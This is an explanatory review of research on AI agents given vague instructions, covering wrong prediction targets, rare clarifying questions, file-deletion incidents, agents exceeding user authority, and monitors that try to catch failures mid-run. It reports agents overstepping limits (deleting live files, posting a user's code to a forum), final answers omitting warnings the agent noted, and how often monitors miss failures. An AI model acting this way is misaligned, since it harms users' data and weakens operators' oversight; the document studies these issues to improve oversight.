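When the scoring rule was missing, the agents optimized for a wrong one in 5% to 18% of runs. In the pizza task, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. In another 8% to 49% of runs, the agents submitted something close to empty, such as a copy of the sample file. Stoisser and colleagues count these as silent failures too, but most of them are probably not mismatches. When the agents could ask about the scoring rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro still submitted such files in 33% of runs, the same as before, and GPT-5.4 Nano's rate fell only from 49% to 46%. The rate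 fell sharply only for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 21% to 5%.

### From working notes to final answer

In 64% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash wrote explicitly that the target was unclear, and in another 25% its notes contained hints of this. But its final answer never invited a correction, and an operator who read only that answer would have missed the warning in the log.

However, the notes are an uneven source of warnings. Their recall for outright statements ranges from 0% to 64%, depending on the model. Their precision is unknown because the audit covered only ambiguous tasks, and agents might make similar remarks about clear ones. When the scoring rule was missing, the notes contained no sign that the agent had noticed in 91% to 100% of runs. This may be because a missing scoring rule, unlike two unexplained columns, isn't visible in the data, and agents have familiar defaults to fall back on.

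*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap with short factual questions in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized well over half of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so the first result somewhat overstates how well they recognize ambiguity.

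Listing its open questions may not change what an agent does. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes agents that were told to explore the data, draw up a ranked list of clarification questions, and ask them before writing a final database query. The agents often asked a few and then wrote the query without resolving the others or judging them irrelevant. An operator who can see the list can compare it with the questions the agent asks.

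Agents that write research reports also tend to go ahead without asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort agents' responses by whether they asked the user, stated an assumption, or showed no sign of noticing that something was missing. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and showed no sign of noticing in 55% to 74%. The reports met the original, more specific requests much less well than reports written from those requests did, but their citations supported their claims about as often, so a reader who checked the sources would have found little wrong.

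In three of four comparisons, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious, while the gaps they miss may be mild enough for them to guess correctly. If so, an operator should treat a stated assumption as a reason to reply, even when it is phrased as a formality.

### The line that fixes the target

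In the bike task, a single line of code, such as `y = train["val_1"]`, sets the prediction target and reveals the agent's choice. Every agent opens the table and lists its columns, whichever target it has in mind, so those steps have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The line that sets the target has a very large ratio, because an agent that meant to predict `val_2` would hardly ever write `val_1` there.

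A script can't train a model until it has a target, so the line that sets the target has to come after the agent loads the data and before the first training run. The choice of model, the tuning and the final predictions all depend on that line. Runs in the study took about an hour on average, though many finished in minutes. Someone who noticed the line as the agent wrote it could often have saved most of that time.

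That person would need to be watching the code and to know which column was right. An automated monitor that is given only the ambiguous prompt can watch the code but can't determine which column is right. It could still detect that there was a choice by listing the columns that are in the training table but not in the test table. This check alone would raise false alarms. The clear version of the bike task has three such columns, but the prompt and the sample file showing the prediction format both name the one to predict. The monitor would therefore also have to check whether the prompt or the sample file specifies the column.

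When the scoring rule is missing, the sign may come later. In the pizza task, it could be the call that gets labels instead of probabilities from the trained model, which an agent may write just before it saves the file. A late sign is less of a problem here because changing that call takes seconds, while a wrong target requires retraining the model.

Research agents have no such line, but their search queries can serve a similar purpose. One question in Wen and colleagues' tests was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the request left out the surgery, one agent's answer shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. If an agent starts searching for lung conditions that the operator never mentioned, the operator can object before the agent writes the report. Vaguer requests led to a larger share of search terms that came from neither the request, the earlier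 searches nor the documents found. Wen and colleagues propose this share as a possible warning sign, but they measured only its average change, not how well it would identify individual cases.

Operators who read only the final answer still have some chance of noticing the agent's choice of target, because four of the five models named it in at least half of their final answers. For someone who knows the data, "I trained the model to predict `val_2`" may be enough. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) suggests that others would overlook it. Its 48 participants, who had some training in statistics, saw the results of AI-generated data analyses, along with the choices behind them and the code. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative statistical model or control variable. Ten more wanted to change one of these but did not say to what.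 The participants had not set the tasks themselves, so an operator with a particular result in mind might do better.

People who saw several analyses side by side gave less weight to an extreme result than people who saw only that result. An agent could similarly report results for both columns. In the experiment, however, human experts supplied the alternatives, whereas an agent has to notice that there are two candidate columns before it can show both.

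### What one question recovers

In another version of the experiment, the agent could ask one question of up to 50 words before it started modeling, when an answer could still prevent any wasted work. A language model that knew the intended reading answered truthfully, but only what the agent had literally asked.

With this one question, the share of runs on a wrong target fell from 43% to 2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 59% to 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Depending on the model, the agents recovered 60% to 89% of the score they had lost to the ambiguity. When the scoring rule was missing, hardly any of them still optimized for a wrong one. Missing information had therefore caused much of the damage, and the agents could mostly use it once they had it.

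GPT-5.4 gained less and still pursued a wrong target in 24% of runs. It asked a question on 94% of the ambiguous tasks under this kind of prompt, so it must often have asked about something other than the target or failed to use the answer. Real operators may be slow to reply or unsure themselves, so Stoisser and colleagues treat the recovery as an upper limit.

### Asking too often or too rarely

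The agents in that experiment knew they could ask. To find out whether they could tell when a question was needed, Stoisser and colleagues also gave them clear tasks and compared two prompts. The permissive prompt allowed the agent to ask one question. The cautious prompt instructed it to ask only if it could not resolve the ambiguity from the prompt and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell below shows how often the agent asked on ambiguous tasks, followed by how often it asked on clear ones.

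| Model | Unclear target, permissive | Unclear target, cautious | Missing scoring rule, permissive | Missing scoring rule, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
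| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

The best result came from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cautious prompt. It asked for clarification on 94% of the tasks with an unclear target and on none of the tasks with a clear one. Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well. The same caution led GPT-5.4 to miss two-thirds of the unclear targets and every omitted scoring rule.

Under the permissive prompt, a question from an agent often did not indicate a mismatch. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked every time. On clear tasks with a known target, 88% of its questions were about matters of taste, and most of the other models' unnecessary questions were also about style or asked for help that the answerer was not allowed to give. An operator would have had to read each question to find out whether it revealed a mismatch.

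Unnecessary questions would be a bigger nuisance in ordinary work, where fewer tasks are ambiguous than in the experiment. If 10 in 100 tasks had an unclear target, then at the rates in the table, Gemini 3 Flash under the permissive prompt would ask about 10 necessary questions and 79 unnecessary ones, a precision of 11%. Under the cautious prompt, it would still ask nearly all the necessary questions and only about 2 unnecessary ones, a precision of 84%.

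A prompt that works in one setting may not work in another. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same models in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on tasks with three to five gaps each, most of which became apparent only as the agent worked. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about 22.7% of the gaps, and 54.3% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of the gaps, 59.2%, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant, so it was less accurate than it had been with a single unclear target. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, the rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models.

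Training may help more than changing the prompt's wording. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward that rose with the share of gaps it asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant. The model improved on both measures and completed more tasks. Gains from training on either database work or software engineering carried over to the other.

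## Vague instructions and destructive commands

A data-science agent that trains on the wrong column wastes some computing time, and the operator can run it again. But when an agent deletes files, the operator may not notice until they are gone. Two incidents from late 2026 show that such a loss doesn't always come from a misread request.

### A deleted project and a deleted syllabus

In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026). The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its fixes in the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well, but for the eleventh the agent had to rebuild the test copy. This copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that point to folders elsewhere, in this case in the live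 project. While clearing out the test copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were due for deletion and 48,218 were live. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The story rests on one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

The agent understood the request but was wrong about the file system, so asking what the developer wanted would not have helped. The instruction put the live files off limits, and the agent was clearing the right folder. Listing the mirror's contents would probably have exposed the mistake, because the Windows `dir` command marks junctions and shows where they lead. The last harmless step was therefore the one just before the deletion. The developer might have seen nothing wrong before then, since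 "clear the mirror and rebuild it" was the right plan.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Sina's Chinese report *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) describes the screenshot Baude posted. Before he noticed anything, Claude told him that it had deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, and asked whether he could restore them through Dropbox or wanted it to try. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox.

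His request to "update the page numbers" could mean renumbering the notes themselves or correcting their references to pages in another text. Claude mentioned finding a wrong page reference, which suggests the second. But neither reading involves deleting a syllabus, so a misread request probably doesn't explain the deletion. Claude may have confused the files, or one of its tools may have failed. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which model or interface was involved.

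Here too, the last chance to catch the misunderstanding before it did harm probably came just before the deletion. A list of the files to be deleted would have included one with "Fall 2026 FINAL syllabus" in its name, which clearly didn't belong with the old notes. But the list would have helped only if the agent had waited for Baude to come back from lunch before deleting anything.

### One task in clear and vague words

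In both incidents the operator had said which files the work was about. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when the instruction leaves such things open. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers the work of running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. It has 69 families of tasks, each grounded in a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior. Every family comes with 32 versions of the instruction, which makes 2,208 in total. The versions differ in three ways:

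- **Intent** (four levels): how clearly the user states the action they want and the setting for it.
- **Target** (four levels): how precisely the instruction identifies the thing to act on.
- **Blast radius** (two levels): whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system.

The 32 versions differ only in wording. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so the researchers can attribute differences in behavior to the wording.

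One family involves deleting stale branches (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository). The wording below is invented to illustrate such a family. Suppose the repository contains `login-old`, `login-v1` and `login-test`, and the user wants to delete only `login-old`.

| What is different | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the clear version) | Delete the branch `login-old` in the practice repository. |
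| Vaguer target | Delete the old login branch in the practice repository. |
| Vaguest target | Delete the old one in the practice repository. |
| Vaguer intent | `login-old` is in the way and the release is close. Can you deal with it? |
| Larger blast radius | Delete the branch `login-old` in the repository that all teams deploy from. |

A program compares the system's state before and after each run. If the agent deletes `login-v1`, it has acted on the *wrong target*. If it forces the deletion when an ordinary command would have been enough, its action is *overscope* (broader or more destructive than necessary), even if it picked the right branch. Many runs involve both errors.

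When the instruction describes the target most vaguely, the agent should ask which branch the user means. The scoring doesn't reward asking, because a run counts as a success only if the agent performs the correct action. The success rates for vague instructions therefore partly measure lucky guesses. The rates at which the agent acts on the wrong target or does more than the user asked are more informative.

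### Unclear targets did the most harm

Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of harness and model, with confirmation prompts turned off. OpenCode is a harness that works with models from different companies, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Harness and model | Correct action only | Crossed a boundary | Asked a question | Refused | Stopped without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
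| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The last column covers runs in which the agent only analyzed, planned or reported what it would do. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most successes and the most violations because it acted in 83% of runs, while the Haiku agents acted in about half.

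The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and compares the lowest level of each factor with the highest.

| What became vaguer or riskier | Correct action only | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

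In the logs, when an instruction left the target unclear, agents found a plausible candidate nearby and acted on it. Instructions did less damage when the target was clear but the intended action was vague, because an agent that knows which branch the user means can often work out what to do with it.

The blast radius of a mistake, meaning how far its damage could spread, had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread, and refusals went from 0.5% to 1.0%. The comparison has only two levels, and it may understate agents' caution on a real system because they worked in a container with partly simulated services. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent will be more cautious because a command is dangerous.

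Questions were a better sign of trouble, but only for some kinds of vagueness. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. As intent became vaguer, Claude Code with Haiku asked 30.2%, 33.9% and then 63.1% of the time, but only 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that finds three branches can ask which one to delete, whereas a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about.

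The harness also affected how often the model asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives the model a dedicated way to ask. An agent that doesn't ask may therefore have noticed the same gap in the instructions as one that does.

### Newer agents also exceed their authority

Every model in UnderSpecBench has a newer or larger version. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They turned 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorized into 286 tasks, and listed the actions that would exceed the agent's authority in each. In one task, the user wants to know why some code won't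 compile and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

The models ran each task at two levels of reasoning effort under three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. They exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates for individual combinations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. The true rate may be higher, because the judge looked only for the listed actions. Not all of these cases were misread requests, since a third party had planted malicious instructions in 118 of the 286 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report no separate rate for vague instructions.

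Neither more reasoning nor higher stakes helped much. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.3% of runs with low reasoning effort and 19.1% with high effort. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for stakes fits the blast radius result from UnderSpecBench.

Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so a good result didn't show that an agent had stayed within its authority. A clean first run didn't guarantee that later runs would be clean either. When the researchers ran a sample of 30 tasks three times under every configuration, agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases. Similarly, the developer in September had seen ten repairs go well before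 the eleventh went wrong.

Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that asking caused the difference, and the timing of the questions is a reason to doubt that it did. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and exceeded its authority, the first question came after the first unauthorized action. The simulated user would have refused these actions if the agent had proposed them.

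Such actions can come well before the end of a run. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care for patients. In runs that achieved all the required outcomes, the first permission breach, such as scheduling care without the patient's permission, came at a median of 42% of the way through. In 35% of these runs, it came in the first third. An operator who waits for the agent to raise a concern may therefore hear about it too late.

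### Listing what a command will touch

A destructive command usually reveals how the agent understood the request, since an agent that thinks the user means `login-old` would hardly ever type `git branch -D login-v1`. But if nothing stops the command, the operator sees it only as the damage happens. The harness can give the operator time to step in by printing the targets and waiting before it runs the command.

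The operator needs the *resolved targets*, the files or services the command will reach once the computer has filled in variables, expanded wildcards and followed links, because the command's text may not show them. A command to clear the mirror would have named only the mirror. A command can also contain a variable, which hides the path from the reader. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a collision between variables.

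The list should come from the computer and not from the agent's description. The agent in September believed that the junctions were ordinary folders, so it would probably have described its targets as the old test files. A program that followed the links could have printed:

| Real location | Files to delete |
|---|---|
| Test copy | about 7,300 |
| Live project | 48,218 |

The developer could have spotted the error in seconds from the second row, without reading 55,550 file names. For Baude's files, the names would have been more useful than a count.

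This kind of list can expose a misread request or a wrong belief about the file system, because in either case the operator sees something that should not be there. It won't always show which one occurred. The list comes after plan approval, but it covers details that a plan may leave out.

The computer can usually produce the list quickly, so the main cost is the operator's attention. As with a clarifying question, the chance of an error (*p*) times the time needed to repair it (*R*) has to outweigh the time the operator spends (*q*). But a list helps only if the operator notices the wrong target, so the expected saving is *c* × *p* × *R*, where *c* is the chance of noticing. Here are three invented cases in which 1 deletion in 200 has a wrong target and reading the list takes 10 seconds:

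| Case | *c* | *R* | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files, attentive operator | 50% | 4 hours | 36 seconds |
| Project files, operator who barely looks | 10% | 4 hours | 7 seconds |
| Temporary files, attentive operator | 50% | 2 minutes | 0.3 seconds |

Only the first case justifies the interruption. The second is a realistic danger, because people who see many prompts may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may have been correct, but if a list appeared before every deletion, people would probably approve it just as quickly. It makes more sense to show a list only before deleting things that are hard to replace.

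The harness should decide when to show a list of items to be deleted for approval, since the agents in both studies hardly adjusted to the stakes. Ji and colleagues recommend that harnesses require confirmation for irreversible or broad actions, and that the operating system be able to block the riskiest commands whatever the model does. The harness should delete exactly the items on the approved list, because running the original command again could also delete new files that match the same wildcard.

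A list of targets is less useful when the agent changes a shared setting. If a command names one alert rule that covers dozens of services, the list would show only that rule, which looks harmless. In UnderSpecBench, the agent's actions exceeded the task's scope in 16.0% of runs on tasks involving automated builds and releases, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. For these tasks, the operator would need to see which services the change affects, which is harder to work out than which files a command will delete.

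## When terminal agents go wrong, and whether a monitor can tell

An operator can check a list of files before a deletion, but few people will read every step when a run has dozens. A *monitor*, which is a program or second language model, could read each step as the agent takes it and alert the operator when something looks wrong. The alert has to come while the agent can still recover, so a monitor's value depends on how long recovery remains possible after a mistake.

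Zhao and colleagues measured this for coding agents that work by typing commands in a terminal. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in which the agent gets a written instruction and a program tests the final state of the machine. Seven models from 2025 attempted 89 tasks under three harnesses. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed.

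### Three points in a failed run

In each failed run, the researchers marked the decisive error, the lock-in, and the first observable sign of failure, such as an error message. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked them against the full log.

Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. Half of them had reached their decisive error by step 7 and lock-in by about step 12. Among the failed runs that had an observable sign, the first sign came at a median of about step 16.

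These medians seem to leave five steps for repair. But when Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between decisive error and lock-in within each run, the median was one step. Both figures are right, because the difference between two medians is not the median of the differences. Five invented runs show how this can happen:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 10 |
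| B | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The gap between the decisive error and lock-in also varied in the real runs. The agent locked in at the same step as the error in 39.1% of them, at least three steps later in 43.9%, and more than ten steps later in about a fifth. An alarm two steps after the error would therefore come too late in over half of the runs, but would give an operator plenty of time in many of the others.

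An error message alone is a weak predictor of how a run will end. Such signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, and 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. The agent's next actions may be more informative. The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but only 37% of failed runs included a response before lock-in. This comparison is somewhat biased against failed runs, because in many of them the first signal came only after lock-in.

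### A website in the wrong folder

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose changes the program git records. At step 2, the agent used a single command to search for the repository and move into it. The move failed without an error message, and the agent made the decisive error of taking the lack of output as success. At step 6, it tried to set up a branch, again saw no output, and kept working in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues mark this step as lock-in. The agent spent the next 16 steps writing the pages without an error. At step 23, it tried to add the finished site to the repository, and git returned an error because there was no repository there.

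The agent understood the task but was wrong about which folder it was in. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have revealed the mistake at step 3. A misunderstanding between the person and the agent can leave the same kind of log, with one wrong assumption followed by a long stretch of competent work. A monitor looking for signs of trouble would have found none in those 16 steps. To catch the mistake, it would have had to compare the folder the agent was in with the folder the task required.

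In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` and set rules for who could use it. The agent first tried `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, but it was not installed. The agent then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, got the message "sudo: not found" again, and concluded that it wasn't allowed to create the folder. But `mkdir` had just created the folder, because `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds, and the error came from the second.

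From step 3 on, the agent worked in other places and ended up with a folder under its own home directory, where it set the rules, checked them, and found them correct. The path `/tmp/srv/shared` at step 3 was the sign that something was wrong. Someone who had the instruction at hand could have noticed it, but to anyone else the agent would have seemed to be sensibly working around a missing tool.

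### Which failures concern the task itself

Zhao and colleagues assigned one cause to each decisive error. The last column below shows whether each cause is a misunderstanding of the task or some other reason for failure.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs | Concerns the reading of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment (false premise) | 30.7% | In part |
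| Lacking knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% | No |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% | Yes |
| Choosing a reasonable strategy but carrying it out badly | 8.8% | No |
| An obstacle outside the agent's control | 8.8% | No |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% | No |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | Not directly |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% | Not directly |
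| Other | 0.6% | No |

By this count, between 14.9% and 45.6% of the failures began with the agent working on a different task from the one in the instruction. The range is wide because the published figures don't separate false premises about the task, such as assuming `val_2` is the column to predict, from false premises about the machine, such as the one caused by the missing `sudo`.

A clarifying question would not have helped with the ignored requirements, because the instruction already stated them. Everyday requests probably leave out requirements more often than Terminal-Bench tasks do, because a benchmark's instructions have to match its tests. These shares are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misunderstand requests in ordinary work.

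### What a monitor can tell from the first steps

To test whether a monitor could catch failures during a run, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of a trajectory, called a *prefix*, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 prefixes from 600 runs, half of which had failed. Besides the prefix, one version of the monitor received only the task's name, such as `git-workflow-hack9`, while the other also received the task's main requirements.

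When the monitor reported that a run had locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But it missed most of the cases:

| Cause of the failure | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Outside obstacle | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of ability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All failures | 18.2% | 28.8% |

Knowing the task's requirements did little to help the monitor detect outside obstacles, since an agent that can't install a program gets error messages that anyone can recognize. It helped a lot when the agent ignored a requirement. If a task asks for a report in French and the agent writes a good one in English, nothing in the log looks wrong to a monitor that doesn't know the report should be in French.

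A monitor can rarely detect a misunderstanding from behavior alone, because an agent that has misread a task acts much like a competent agent doing a different task.

In this experiment the requirements already existed in writing. With an underspecified instruction, the operator would first have to state the one that matters.

Even with access to the requirements, the monitor missed 78% of the failures caused by ignoring one of them. One likely reason is that omissions are hard to detect before a run ends, because an agent that hasn't written the documentation by step 10 may still do so at step 20. Another is that the researchers identified lock-in with hindsight, but at the moment it happens, a run that will never recover can look just like one that will.

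The monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. These figures may understate its ability to forecast, because its task was to detect whether the run had *already* locked in. A perfect monitor would never have raised an alarm before then. The low recall after lock-in is stronger evidence that the task is hard.

The 82% precision would also fall in ordinary use, where fewer runs fail. On early prefixes of successful runs, the monitor raised false alarms 2% to 3% of the time. If it checked 100 runs once each and 10 of them had locked in, a recall of 28.8% and a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about three correct alarms and three false ones.

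### Three other detectors

Other researchers have built detectors that rely on different evidence. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on the outcomes of thousands of earlier runs. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, which uses a language model to compare each action with the user's instruction before the action runs. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) uses a language model to search the agent's reasoning for conflicts that the agent mentions but doesn't resolve.

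| Detector | Cases caught | False alarms | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard, on Terminal-Bench | 88% of failed runs | 11% of successful runs | On average, about 30% of the way through the run |
| DeAction, using GPT-5.1 Thinking | 77% of off-task actions | About 7% of sound actions | Before the action |
| Strained coherence, on runs by Qwen3.5-35B | 15 of 28 failed runs | 1 of 16 successful runs | At a median of 84% of the way through |

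The rows are not directly comparable because PrefixGuard predicts failure of any kind, DeAction evaluates single actions, and the strained-coherence detector looks for one habit.

### Learning from how earlier runs ended

After each step, PrefixGuard records which tool the agent used and the tool's input and output. The network then updates a risk score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The threshold is set so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. The figures in the table are for a version that predicts whether the run will eventually fail. A version that predicts failure within the next three steps caught 96% of failed runs, but its alarms came much later.

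PrefixGuard's recall is about three times that of the monitor that read prefixes with the requirements. Part of the difference may arise because all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks appear in both PrefixGuard's training and test data, so the network could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well PrefixGuard works on new tasks. Any alarm in a failed run also counts as correct, even if the agent hasn't made a mistake yet.

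DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model without this training, did much worse than PrefixGuard at predicting failure within three steps. It scored 0.107 and PrefixGuard scored 0.556, on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.07.

A PrefixGuard alarm means that runs like this one often fail, which may only be because the task is hard. The network also can't learn to detect problems that the final test doesn't check for. Huang and colleagues separately took 265 retail customer-service runs that had passed their benchmark's test and checked them against five written rules, such as where a refund may go. They found that 21 runs broke at least one rule. A network trained on the benchmark's outcomes would have learned from those 21 runs as examples of success.

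In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to labeling every step of a failed run as a step toward failure. A failed run may begin with the same sensible steps as a successful one, so those steps get contradictory labels. They instead apply the failure label only from the first serious error that the agent never corrects. They tested both methods on 2,183 runs by web-browsing agents, with five models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

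At the same alarm threshold, the new labels reduced false alarms from 87–93% of successful runs to about 28%. Some of that gap would probably close if the version trained on final outcomes had a higher threshold, since it learned from more steps labeled as failures and would tend to give higher risk scores. The best predictors caught about 44% of failures with false alarms limited to 20%, and 23% to 24% with a limit of 5%. Pan and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes at or after the error, which is a stricter test than PrefixGuard's.

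Their predictors look for repeated actions, loops and errors. Some also prompt the agent ten times for its next action and measure how much the answers differ. In one run, the agent had to set a date in January 2030. It clicked "Previous Month" twice instead of opening the list of years, and the risk score rose. Two steps later, its ten answers named seven different things to click.

These are signs that an agent is lost, but an agent that is sure of the wrong interpretation may not repeat itself or hesitate, and could give the same answer all ten times.

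Two papers from October 2026 give more recent figures. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model to predict failure in teams of agents. The training method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights that worsen its predictions, then trains it to predict correctly despite them. The 8-billion-parameter version classified 91% of runs correctly on a benchmark of mathematics, coding and tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no such training, classified 64% correctly, and GPT-5.4 45%.

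Accuracy fell to 73% on a measure that also rewards early detection. To catch 95% of the failures, the trained model would have had to raise false alarms on 32% of successful runs.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one agent wrote correct code for a median, and another replaced it with code for a maximum while testing it. The predictor raised an alarm at that step, two steps before the test failed. The task in the log called for a median, so the replacement contradicted it. If the user had asked for "the typical value" and privately meant the median, the log would have contained no such contradiction.

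*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes a system that compares an unfinished run with labeled successes and failures on the same task, and predicts the outcome only when its confidence is high enough. At a strict setting, it made early predictions in 45% of customer-service runs and was right in 84% of those. On a set of function-calling tasks, it made early predictions in 37% of runs and was right in 90% of those. It made fewer early predictions in simulated medical consultations, and their accuracy was close to chance.

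The method transferred to new tasks within a benchmark but did no better than an untrained version on unfamiliar benchmarks. It also needs a few labeled runs of the same task. That is practical for training agents, where the same task comes up many times, but an operator with a new request has no such runs to compare.

### Checking each action against the instruction

DeAction doesn't need earlier runs. It considers an action on-task if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. A quick check approves obvious steps. For the rest, the model looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences, and decides whether to approve it. If it rejects an action, it explains why, and the agent can propose another.

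Ning and colleagues tested this on 2,264 actions that people had labeled, 1,000 of them off-task. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, precision was 89.9%. Two earlier methods reached only about 50% to 60% with most models. Flagging every action would have given a precision of 44%.

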